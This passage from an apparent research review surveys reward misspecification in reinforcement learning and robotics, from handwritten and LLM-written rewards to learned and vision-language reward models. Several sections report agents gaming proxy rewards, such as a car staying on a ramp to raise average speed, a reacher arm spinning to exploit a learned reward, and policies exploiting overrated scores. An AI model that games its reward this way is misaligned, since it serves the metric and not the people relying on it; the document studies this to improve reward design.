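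In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a highway, and its proxy reward was the average speed of all cars. Agents with small networks merged and slightly slowed the traffic, while those with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp and never merged. A hypothetical example shows how stopping can earn a higher reward. If 20 cars drive at 100 km/h and merging slows everyone to 95 km/h, the average speed of all 21 cars is 95 km/h. If the joining car stays on the ramp and the others keep their speed, the average is 95.2 km/h, even though the passengers in the stopped car never arrive.

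In most of the environments that Pan and colleagues tested, the proxy and intended rewards were positively correlated even when reward hacking occurred. Extrapolating from weaker agents would not have predicted the abrupt changes. The researchers also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but on at least one task, each detector did worse than chance or only slightly better.

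The experiments also show that a faulty proxy can be harmless. In Riverraid, the intended reward was the game score, but one proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Agents with larger networks shot less but survived longer and scored more points.

This is good evidence that a reward can work with a weak optimizer and fail with a stronger one, but all four environments were simulations, and Pan and colleagues chose the intended rewards as well as the proxies. Their choice matters most in the insulin task, where the agent reduced the patient's health risk. They counted this as a failure because their intended reward was the lowest expected cost, which might be what a poorer patient wants, but many patients would prefer the agent's treatment.

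### Mistaken beliefs about the robot or its surroundings

*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) defines misspecification in terms of what the person expects the robot to do. An expectation sets a limit on how often the robot visits certain states. The coffee robot's owner might expect it never to enter the space above a laptop and to reach the person who is waiting. The person also has a mental model of what the robot's actions do and an idea of which policies it will choose for a given reward.

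They call a reward human-sufficient if every policy the person thinks the robot might choose meets all the expectations in the person's own model. Such a reward is misspecified if at least one of its optimal policies in the real environment violates an expectation. A policy that meets every expectation in the real environment is expectation-aligned.

In Mechergui and Sreedharan's main example, a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but the supervisor believes the reverse. Any reward that looks right to the supervisor therefore makes the robot press the wrong switch. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that sometimes no single reward can work in both the supervisor's model of the environment and the real one.

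The example has limited scope because its reward depends on which switch the robot presses. If the supervisor could reward reaching the safe state, the same reward would work with either wiring. A designer's mistaken belief about the robot is therefore most dangerous when the reward is for the robot's actions rather than their result.

Mistaken beliefs about a robot can also cause omissions from its reward function. An owner who wrongly thinks a robot cannot jump onto a table won't include a penalty for doing so. Correcting the belief would probably prompt the owner to add one.

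Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm uses the written reward to infer what the person may have expected. It computes the policies that are optimal in the person's model of the task, which it assumes the robot knows. It treats states that none of these policies visit as possibly forbidden, and states that all of them visit as possible goals. The robot then looks for a policy in the real environment that avoids every possibly forbidden state and reaches every possible goal. If there isn't one, the robot asks the person about the states that cause the conflict, updates its two lists and tries again. A robot that could jump onto the table would therefore look for another route first, and ask before jumping if it found none.

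Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm in small grid worlds where the person's model was wrong about obstacles, doors or a moving walkway. It asked between 1.4 and 14.3 questions per task on average, and took less than five minutes even on the largest grids. An existing method that also asks questions solved none of the tasks within 30 minutes. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which asks nothing, violated about one to six expectations per task on average, but that comparison is weak because they had removed the method's main inference step. The program also answered its own questions from the correct solution, whereas a real user might misunderstand them. A real robot would first have to find out what the user believes.

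### How designers write rewards in practice

Textbooks advise designers to reward results rather than the means of achieving them. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driverless cars and found that 13 clearly did not follow this advice. Some rewarded a car for staying near the centre of its lane, and one penalized it for changing lanes, which discourages it from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily. This process probably catches the most blatant loopholes, but only under the conditions in which the designers test the car.

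Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to write a reward for a simulated agent on a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its task is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger. The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

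Twenty-five of the 30 participants wrote rewards that worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 wrote rewards that worked in the harder layouts, where the food and water were in opposite corners. Participants knew that the layout would vary, and the program chose a new one at random each time they trained an agent.

Booth and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to participants judging each state separately. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. This ranking seems sensible, but an agent maximizing its total points does best by staying at the water and drinking forever, which earns 0.3 points at almost every step. Most participants (83%) judged states separately, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

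By trial and error, participants also fitted their rewards to a particular learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues found that, of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final one worked in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their final one with at least one standard algorithm. Most participants were students, and all the evidence comes from one artificial task. Still, designing a reward for a real robot may be harder, because it usually has more than four numbers and its designers cannot compute the best policy to check it.

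Knox and colleagues offer eight sanity checks for reward functions, including a comparison between crashing and staying parked. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers driverless cars, found no other comprehensive method for validating rewards. It notes that some of the checks are impractical to do by hand in a domain as complex as driving.

### Rewards written by language models

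Language models can now do much of this trial and error. The best-known system is NVIDIA's Eureka, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023 using OpenAI's GPT-4. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) describes how it works. Eureka gives the language model the simulator's code, and the model writes a batch of reward functions in Python. The system trains policies on them, keeps the most promising reward functions and has the model refine them. According to *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), Eureka reached the level of human experts in 83% of 29 simulated environments but needed many full training runs.

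These results suggest that a language model can turn a measure of success into a reward about as well as an expert can, but they don't show that the measure is right. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) points out that Eureka's environments came with fitness functions that scored the trained policies. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design* calls it a serious limitation that Eureka cannot define good performance for itself. If the fitness function ignores laptops, nothing in the search removes a reward that makes a robot carry coffee over one. On this evidence, language models can reduce errors in shaping and weighting, but they reproduce any omission in the measure of success.

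Language models that write reward functions also introduce errors. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) classifies failures in tasks where success is rare. These failures include too much reward for intermediate steps, code based on a misunderstanding of the environment or its programming interface, and, less often, intermediate rewards too weak to guide learning. The paper proposes diagnostic checks to flag such failures while the language model is still revising the reward.

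A language model may catch more errors if it can see what the robot does. *RDA* (2026) compares Eureka, running on GPT-5, with a system that also reviews the robot's trajectories visually. Eureka's feedback consists of the average, lowest and highest values of each part of the reward, which would not reveal a laptop under the mug if the reward had no laptop term. A visual review could, but the reviewing model has the same task instructions as Eureka. If the instructions don't mention laptops, the model would have to recognize the danger from general knowledge.

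*Agentic Robot Creation* automates more of the process. It includes a small version of Eureka's search using GPT-6 Astra, a much newer OpenAI model. The agent builds the simulated task and the evaluator before it writes any rewards, then compares four candidate rewards over two rounds, with no handwritten rule for choosing between them. Nobody has to supply a fitness function, but the same model now writes both the reward and the test. If the evaluator doesn't account for laptops, the reward probably won't either, and the gap will not show up in the robot's scores.

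## Errors in rewards learned from people

Designers who don't trust a reward written by themselves or a language model can have the robot learn one from its users. The coffee robot's owner knows that coffee ruins laptops even if the designers forgot it, and she can push the arm away from her laptop. But the robot senses only a force on its arm. To turn that force into a reward, the designers must decide which features the robot measures, which other pushes the owner could have given, and how her choices depend on what she wants. They also assume that she will give her corrections in rooms like those the robot will meet later. Human data therefore replace the handwritten weights, but the learned reward still depends on the designers' assumptions, and a wrong assumption can distort everything the owner teaches the robot.

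### Features the robot lacks

A robot can learn only the rewards in its hypothesis space, the set of reward functions it can represent. If the owner cares about something that none of the robot's features measures, the right reward is not in that set, and the robot cannot learn it however much the owner teaches it.

In the earlier example of learning from pushes, the robot had a laptop feature, and two pushes were enough to send it around the laptop. Suppose instead that route length is its only feature. The straight route takes 10 steps and the detour 12, the weight on length starts at −1, and the step size is still 0.1. Each push onto the detour adds 0.1 × (12 − 10) = 0.2 to the weight. After five pushes the weight is 0 and the two routes tie. A sixth push raises it to 0.2, and the robot takes the detour because it now scores longer routes higher. This keeps the laptop safe, but the robot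 will also take the longer route when the table is empty.

A robot that keeps track of its uncertainty can still become confident in the wrong reward. Suppose it considers three possible weights on length, −1, 0 and 1, equally likely at first, and uses the Boltzmann model with β = 1. After the owner has demonstrated the detour three times, the robot assigns a probability of 84% to the weight of 1. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the hypotheses the robot has, so one of them can gain probability even when all are wrong. Bobu and colleagues criticize earlier methods for this and have the robot infer β as well, because a low value can indicate that a feature is missing.

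Bobu and colleagues argue that even a larger hypothesis space, such as a neural network that takes in raw sensor data, may not include everything a person cares about. A larger space can also make this gap harder to detect, because some wrong hypothesis will fit each push, and only a lot of varied input will reveal that no single hypothesis fits every push.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) measured how a missing feature affects a reward learned by a neural network in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. In their simulated task, a robot arm feeds a patient with a spoon. The network learned a reward from comparisons between pairs of trajectories, and the researchers then trained a policy on that reward. When the network's inputs included the food, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. When they did not, it succeeded 4% of the time, because the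 robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so that information was necessary for learning the reward but not for doing the task.

A reward network can also fail to learn a feature when it has the raw data for it. In another of Tien and colleagues' tasks, the robot scratches an itch on a person's arm. It has to touch the right area, move far enough between touches and not press too hard. The reward network had all the necessary measurements but never learned how they combine, even with more data, a larger network and error-free comparisons. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added one input that recorded whether the robot had just scratched.

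### Options the person did not have

The sum in the Boltzmann formula runs over the person's choice set, the options she could have chosen, and the robot has to assume what they were. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when the robot's assumed choice set differs from the person's real one. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches her eye and she doesn't notice a cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes she considered both packs infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

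The coffee robot can make the same mistake. Suppose the owner guides the arm by hand but cannot reach far enough to take it around the laptop. She can only choose between a path with 2 steps above the laptop and one with 3, and she chooses the one with 2. The robot initially gives equal probability to laptop weights of −1 and +1 per step, with β = 1. The paths are otherwise equal.

| Steps above the laptop on the paths the robot assumes she had | Robot's belief that she wants to avoid the laptop |
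|---|---|
| 2 or 3 (correct) | 73% |
| 0, 1, 2 or 3 | 27% |
| 0, 1 or 2 | 12% |

Under the last assumption, the owner appears to have chosen the worst available path for protecting the laptop, so the robot infers the opposite of what she wants.

Freedman and colleagues classify a robot's mistakes about which options a person had by how the robot's assumed set overlaps with the person's real set, and by whether the person could have chosen the best option in either set. They leave out cases where the person chooses something outside the assumed set, because the robot can then detect the mistake and fall back on a safe policy. They simulated 24 pairs of choice sets for each class of mistake, in small grid worlds with lava. Regret here is the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options.

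| Could the person choose the best option? | Robot's assumed set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| Yes | Partly overlapping | −0.001 |
| No | Too large | 0.23 |
| No | Partly overlapping | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong choice set often did no harm. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst being 24.7. These cases have the same cause as the peanut-sized coffee example above. The person's choice can be the worst option in the robot's set only when the two sets partly overlap and the best option is out of reach.

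Freedman and colleagues prove why the first two rows mirror each other. If the person would choose the same option from either set, swapping the person's set with the robot's turns a loss into a gain of the same size. If each pair of sets is also as likely to occur one way round as the other, the expected regret is zero.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming a large set of options, which makes the most harmful class of mistake less likely. This is reasonable but offers limited protection. In the coffee example, the set of four paths was too large, and the robot still inferred the opposite of the owner's preference. Freedman and colleagues also simulated a person who considered only demonstrations that end at the goal, and so overlooked a path that avoided the lava. The robot's set included that path and all of the person's, and its regret was 0.67. The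 researchers drew the other choice sets at random, which they acknowledge is unrealistic, so the averages are weak evidence of how often real users would cause each class of mistake.

### A wrong model of how people choose

Even with the right features and options, the robot needs a rule that connects what people want to what they do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, asked how far an error in that rule can distort the inferred reward. The robot's rule is a function f from reward functions to policies, but the person's behaviour follows a different function, g. The robot observes the policy g(R*) produced by the true reward R*, and finds a reward R′ for which f(R′) is the same policy. The rule is robust to the error if R′ is always within some small distance ε of R*.

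Skalse and Abate compare the two rewards using the STARC distance. Comparing them number by number would not be useful, because multiplying a reward by ten changes every number but no decision. Two other kinds of change also leave the ranking of policies intact. One moves reward between earlier and later steps, with an adjustment for discounting, and the other moves it between the possible outcomes of an action without changing their average. The calculation takes the smallest reward function that these two kinds of change can produce from each reward, scales both to length 1, and halves the straight-line distance between them. A distance of 0 means that the two reward functions rank all policies identically, and 1 means that they rank them in exactly opposite orders. Most pairs are about 0.5 apart, which means they are roughly unrelated.

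In a continuous rule, such as the Boltzmann model, small changes in the reward lead to small changes in the policy. By the central theorem, for any such rule, every ε below 1 and every δ above 0, there are two reward functions more than ε apart whose policies differ by no more than δ. An arbitrarily small departure from the model in a person's behaviour can therefore lead the robot to learn a reward that is almost the opposite of the true one. This remains true even if all the reward functions considered have the same overall size.

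Suppose the owner scores the detour 0.001 points above the direct path. With β = 1, she takes the detour 50.025% of the time, while an owner with the opposite preference takes it 49.975% of the time. A shift of 0.05 percentage points in how often she takes the detour is enough to make the robot infer the wrong preference. In this example the mistake matters little to the owner, because she hardly cares which path the robot takes.

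Skalse and Abate's claim that "very mild misspecification" can cause very large errors also applies to two other parts of the model. The discount factor sets how much less people value a reward for each step they have to wait, and the transition function is the robot's model of what actions do. Skalse and Abate prove that if either is wrong by any amount, the standard rules cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5.

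A version of their discounting example shows why. Two reward functions differ only in how they treat a stop at the kitchen counter. The second gives 900 extra points for stopping and takes away 1,000 points one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later loss counts as 900 points and cancels the gain, so a robot that assumes this factor cannot tell the two functions apart. If the person's real factor is 0.91, the loss counts as 910 points, and the stop is worth 10 points less under the second function than under the first.

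Errors about how a robot moves have a similar effect. Suppose a robot on a slippery floor tries to move right and ends up directly right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 point for each outcome. Another subtracts 1 point for moving directly right and gives 2 points for either diagonal. Both average 1 point on the slippery floor, so they are equivalent there. On a dry floor, where the robot always moves directly right, the first function gives 1 point for the move and the second subtracts 1.

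Some errors in the model are harmless. A wrong value of β changes the scale of the inferred reward but not the ranking of policies. However, this result assumes a single β, so it doesn't cover cases like Merker and colleagues' simulated teacher, which neglects some features.

These are worst-case results, and a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee. The bad pair in the discounting example needs bonuses and penalties of about a thousand points that nearly cancel, and a robot whose reward function uses a few sensible features might be unable to represent them. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of their negative results, but the restricted set must still contain the true reward. Designers who restrict the set to protect against a wrong model of how people choose are therefore more likely to leave out a feature.

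### Spurious correlations in the data

A robot can also learn the wrong reward when that reward fits the data as well as the right one. *CIVIL* (2025), which is about learning from camera images, describes a robot that learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to locate the bowl instead of the cup. It would then grasp the cup every time in training but miss it when somebody moves the bowl.

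Causal confusion occurs when a learner relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's actions but doesn't cause them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) identified it as a basic problem for robots that copy people. Extra information can make such a robot perform worse, since each new input is another possible source of misleading correlations. The misleading input is often the robot's own previous action, as *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes. If a demonstrator repeats the previous command on 95 of every 100 steps, a policy that always repeats it will be right 95% of the time but will never start moving or begin a turn.

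The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes the remedy proposed in the 2019 work in two stages. The robot first learns policies for many different guesses about which inputs matter, then tests them by intervening in the environment. The researchers had validated this remedy only in simplified settings. A later method, OREO, groups the pixels of an image into objects and hides whole objects at random during training. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked, and reports that combining this approach with OREO works better than OREO alone. Gaze could separate the cup from the bowl if demonstrators look mostly at the cup.

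Causal confusion also affects rewards learned from comparisons. Tien and colleagues tested this in three simulated tasks: feeding, scratching, and Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. They used the true reward to label 52,326 pairs of trajectories, trained a reward network on the labels, and checked its accuracy on new pairs of the same kind. Then they trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

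| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

(The feeding robot did worse here than in the comparison with and without food data, where it reached 97% with the full inputs.)

The policies failed because of errors in the learned reward, not too little training. In Reacher, the failed policy scored 45.0 under the learned reward, while the successful one scored 3.4. The failed policy folded up the arm and spun it. In the training data, fast-moving joints had coincided slightly more often with high reward, and by spinning, the arm reached speeds far beyond any in those data.

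The feeding robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. Nearly all the training trajectories approached from the front, where the distance to the mouth and the signed difference in position decrease together. If the spoon is 10 cm in front of the mouth, both are 10, and at the mouth both are 0. Past the mouth, the signed difference becomes negative, so a reward for decreasing it keeps rising as the robot moves the spoon farther away.

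Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the Reacher policy but didn't help in the feeding task, where the misleading input was also relevant to the task. Errors in the comparisons made the policies worse even though the networks' accuracy on new pairs stayed high. Some networks with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. Tien and colleagues tried penalizing the policy for moving away from the training data, but the policy exploited the penalty and performed even worse.

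All the labels came from a formula, and each result in the table averages only three training runs, so the exact percentages may not carry over to people teaching real robots. The finding about accuracy is more general, because a test on familiar trajectories cannot measure errors in unfamiliar ones, and optimizing a policy pushes it towards trajectories the reward overrates.

### Goal misgeneralization

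A policy can pursue the wrong goal even if its reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrated this in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts on the left, avoids obstacles and enemies, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end. Only the coin had ever earned a reward, but in every training level the agent could get it by running to the end.

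Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the agent is still capable of the intended task in the new setting. They give the example of an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had trained alongside a partner that did so. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe the penalty it received for each wrong sphere.

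Shah and colleagues found the sphere example in an existing agent, but they designed many of their other examples to produce the failure, so those do not show how common it is. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random more often during training made the failure rarer, but this remedy requires designers to know what to vary. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that another agent learned to pursue the coin after further training, without reward, in levels where the coin had been moved.

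The boundary between goal misgeneralization and a spurious correlation in the reward is less clear when the reward is itself learned. Suppose the designers of CoinRun had trained a reward model on people's comparisons of runs in the original levels. Every correct comparison would fit both "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end". If the reward model learned the second, the agent would still run past a relocated coin, but now because its reward was wrong.

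The designers could distinguish the two cases by moving the coin and scoring two runs with the reward model, one that collects the coin and one that goes to the end. If the coin run scores higher, the reward is right and the policy has misgeneralized; if it scores lower, the reward is misspecified. Tien and colleagues used this kind of comparison to check that their learned rewards scored the failed policies above the successful ones.

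This check requires a reward model that someone can query, and a robot that only copies demonstrations has none. The robot that learned to find the bowl fits both descriptions, because its demonstrations were correct and it reaches skilfully for the wrong place. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) treats goal misgeneralization as one possible result of causal confusion, which suits such cases better than a strict division between the descriptions.

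Whether such an error is misgeneralization or misspecification depends partly on what one counts as the specification. If the specification is the set of human comparisons, a reward model that learned "reach the right-hand end" has itself misgeneralized from correct data. If the specification is the reward model, then the specification is wrong. Shah and colleagues could not tell whether misgeneralization or wrong feedback explained a real case. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI had trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. If its training had contained few harmful questions, it might have misgeneralized from being informative about innocent ones. But if the people rating its answers had favored informative answers to harmful questions, the feedback was wrong. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that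 the raters had disagreed with one another.

For a robot with a reward model, the fix depends on whether the model gives a higher score to a run that collects the coin or one that goes to the end of the level. If the run that collects the coin scores higher, more training with the same reward in varied levels should correct the policy. If the run to the end scores higher, that training would reinforce the mistake, and the designers need new comparisons from levels where the coin is not at the end.

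## Language instructions and pretrained reward models

Broad pretraining might free designers from guessing which conditions to vary in training. A network trained on images and text from the internet has already encountered laptops, tablets and spilled coffee, so the coffee robot's designers may not need to think of them. The owner would state her task in a sentence, one pretrained network would act on it, and another would score the result.

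If this worked, it would matter much less that designers can check a robot only in conditions they have considered. But it can work only if knowledge of laptops affects both how the robot moves and how the second network scores its behaviour.

### Instructions as task specifications

A vision-language-action policy usually learns by imitation. It takes the robot's camera images o and an instruction c, and computes π(a | o, c), a probability distribution over the robot's next few actions a. The same network can make the robot fetch a cup or open a drawer, depending on the instruction.

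An instruction is a much coarser specification than a reward function. "Bring me the coffee" separates runs that deliver the coffee from runs that don't, but it doesn't rank the successful runs. The owner could add "and don't carry it over my laptop", but then she has to foresee the risk herself, where previously the designers had to.

A language instruction can leave even the goal incomplete. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, note that an instruction rarely includes the constraints that make a result correct. Before labeling videos of robots at work, they had to specify which objects and destinations counted in each task, how many items the robot had to handle and what it had to do first. They also needed rules for when a result had to last. For example, a book has to stay on the shelf, but a button press still counts after the robot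 has moved on.

Developers can supplement a language instruction with a reward model, which scores how well the robot's behaviour matches the instruction. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) describe two uses for these models. Developers can train the policy further to raise its expected score. During deployment, the robot can also sample several action sequences, predict the outcome of each, and carry out the one with the highest score. In both uses, errors in the scores limit how much the policy can improve, and a poor reward model can make the policy worse. Liang and colleagues cite a study of the generalist policy π0 in which an action-scoring model called RoboMonkey cut π0's success in simulation to under a fifth on instructions designed to expose failures.

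### Success, progress and preference scores

A general reward model takes a video and an instruction and returns one score for the whole run or a score for each frame. It is usually a vision-language model (a network trained on images and text) that developers have prompted or trained further on robot videos.

Different reward models measure different things. Suppose the robot sets a lidded cup of coffee beside its owner and then knocks it onto the floor.

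| Type of score | Question | What should happen when the cup falls |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Has the robot completed the task? | Changes from yes to no |
| Progress | How much of the task is complete? | Drops |
| Preference | Which of two runs is better? | This run ranks below one in which the cup stays put |
| Expected return | How much reward can this policy still earn? | May stay high if the robot can pick the cup up |

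Liang and colleagues sorted 114 methods by what their output measures and found that these different quantities are all called "reward". Some models return several of them. For example, Robometer, a reward model that appears in several of the studies below, gives success, progress and preference scores from one network.

Developers commonly fit preference scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β = 1. Adding 10 to every run's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the comparisons cannot establish which score means that the task is complete. A robot can use these scores to choose the best of ten attempts, but not to decide whether that attempt succeeded.

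Progress scores need a label for every frame, and people rarely have time to provide them. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) based the labels on each frame's position in the video. They took 11 evenly spaced frames from each video and labelled them 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. This takes little effort, but if one demonstrator carries coffee over a laptop and another goes around it, the frame halfway through each video gets the same label of 0.5. The model learns from these labels that later frames are better, which is true of most successful demonstrations.

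Rough scores can still be useful. The extra training barely improved how often Wu and colleagues' progress model predicted the exact label, from 13.1% to 13.9%, but it raised how often the model came within 0.2 of the label from 42% to 51%. Policies trained with the model on new simulated tasks succeeded more often than those that had only imitated demonstrations.

### What RoboReward achieved

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence, in *RoboReward*, that a general reward model can replace a handwritten one. They needed more examples of failure, because Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million robot demonstrations, consists mostly of successes. They created failures by changing the instructions paired with videos. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot gets 5 out of 5 for that instruction, partial credit for "place pepper in the shelf",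 and 1 for "clean the pot on the stove". They also cut successful videos short to show unfinished tasks, and added real failures from RoboArena, a project in which people at several sites test generalist policies on real robots and score the results.

Lee and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, on 45,072 graded examples. They compared 22 models on 2,831 examples whose grades a person had checked. The larger RoboReward model, with 8 billion parameters, was off by 0.67 grade points on average. The same network without this training was off by 0.89, OpenAI's GPT-5 by 0.81, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model specialized in reasoning about robots, by 0.91. When the smaller RoboReward model was trained without the artificial failures, its error rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

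Lee and colleagues also used the larger model to train a real robot arm on two tasks that neither the policy nor the reward model had encountered in training: moving a toy monkey onto a towel and pulling out a drawer. They compared the results with those from training on a person's judgments of success and on scores from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5.

| Source of reward | Monkey task | Drawer task |
|---|---|---|
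| None (policy before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

Nobody wrote a reward function for either task, so the results give real support to the claim about pretraining. But each figure comes from only 20 trials. On the monkey task, RoboReward's lead over Gemini (10 successes to 2) is convincing, but the person's lead over RoboReward (15 to 10) could be partly due to chance. Both tasks are also short and have an obvious outcome, and a success rate does not show whether the arm knocked something over on the way.

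RoboReward's accuracy also depended heavily on the source of the video. On videos of one two-armed robot, its average error was 1.39 points, about twice its overall error. GPT-5's error ranged from 0.28 on one set of videos to 1.37 on another. This variation makes it hard to predict how well either model would do with a new robot in a new room.

### High scores for careless and unsafe behaviour

Tian and colleagues tested whether reward models' scores reflect how a robot carries out a task. Using runs from RoboArena, they counted how often a reward model ranked two runs of the same task in the same order as the person who had scored them. Random guessing would agree half the time. They tested three models: GPT-5, prompted to estimate progress using the GVL method; ReWiND, trained on demonstrations and altered copies of them; and Robo-Dopamine, a vision-language model trained to predict progress.

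The three models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects. Agreement fell as tasks became more delicate, and was 52% to 62% for tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard. The models often gave high scores to runs that people had marked down for poor execution, unsafe contact or shortcuts that only resembled the task.

Mentioning a laptop in an instruction may not be enough to protect it. Tian and colleagues told a robot to lift a lid and put it on a table "without colliding with the bowl". The lid hit the bowl, but all three reward models kept raising their scores. This is a single video from their own laboratory, but it shows that adding a constraint to an instruction doesn't guarantee that a reward model will enforce it.

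Tian and colleagues blame a lack of recorded failures. They argue that the countless accidents vision-language models have encountered online rarely involve robots and don't come with people's judgments of how bad they are. Their experiment supports this argument. Adding written descriptions of common failures to GPT-5's prompt barely improved its rankings. Adding videos of the failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding videos with a score for every moment improved it by about 10% even on the hardest tasks. But the researchers took these failures from the same tasks on which they tested the model, so the experiment doesn't show that recorded failures help with failures nobody has recorded.

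Cameras miss signals such as force and touch, which may limit what reward models can judge in general. That doesn't explain these errors, though, because people could judge the runs well without those signals.

### Scores that follow the clock

GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and Liang and colleagues have since tested much newer models. Their benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, contains 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. Learned policies controlled the robots, so the failures arose naturally. Annotators marked, frame by frame, when the robot completed part of the task and when it lost progress. The researchers tested 27 reward models, including general vision-language models such as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

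The best models were good at judging finished runs. GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete of several attempts at a task at least three-quarters of the time, while a random choice would have been right less than half the time. Such scores are good enough for choosing which recordings to train on.

The same models were much worse at following a run as it happened. The benchmark compares their scores one second apart and checks whether the scores rise or fall with the actual state of the task.

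| Model | Share of real setbacks it registered | Share of its reported setbacks that were real |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given the whole video | 24% | 74% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given two frames at a time | 36% | 33% |
| RynnValue-4B | 51% | 15% |
| Robometer-4B | 26% | 18% |
| RoboReward-4B | 4% | 21% |

RoboReward did poorly partly because its five grades are too coarse to show small changes. Its developers built it to grade whole runs, and it was among the best at picking out completed ones. The other models either missed most setbacks or reported many that had not happened. In one run, a robot putting books away knocked over the shelf after about 20 seconds. Only five of the nine models shown for that run lowered their scores, and two ended with higher scores than before the shelf fell.

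This weakness can be hard to detect because the usual test of a progress score measures how closely the score tracks elapsed time in successful demonstrations. Liang and colleagues ran a control that ignored the video and reported only the time elapsed. It got a perfect result on this test, ahead of all the reward models, but it never registered a setback.

Runs that violated the instruction were the hardest to judge. Dropping a cup is an obvious setback on video, but when a robot places the cup neatly on the wrong shelf, every movement looks successful, and the mistake is visible only when the video is compared with the instruction. General vision-language models detected dropped objects much more often than wrong destinations. Even the best specialized model detected at most half of the wrong placements.

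The models also judged tasks they could not observe. More than a third of the single camera views in the benchmark showed too little to judge the task fully, perhaps because the robot's arm blocked the view. Nearly all the models did worse on such views. When a view contained no evidence about the task, most models that compared two frames at a time still reported progress. The coffee robot's reward model could also score a delivery as successful while the arm hid the laptop from the camera.

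No model could output "cannot tell" when it lacked evidence, partly because the interfaces required a score or a comparison and didn't offer that option. Vision-language models given the whole video kept their scores nearly constant when there was nothing to judge, which may be the closest available response. Extra cameras also helped the models designed to take several views separately.

### Training a policy against a reward model

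Errors in a reward model matter more when a policy trains on its scores, because the policy learns to do more of whatever the model overrates. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, showed that this behavior can increase even as the robot gets better at its task. They trained a simulated arm to open the middle of several drawers, using scores from reward models that stayed fixed during training. They counted a run as a wrong-object failure if the arm opened the upper drawer instead. Before training, the arm succeeded in 17.2% of runs and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

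| Reward used in training | Change in success (percentage points) | Change in wrong-object failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's record of whether the task was complete | +13.9 | +1.6 |

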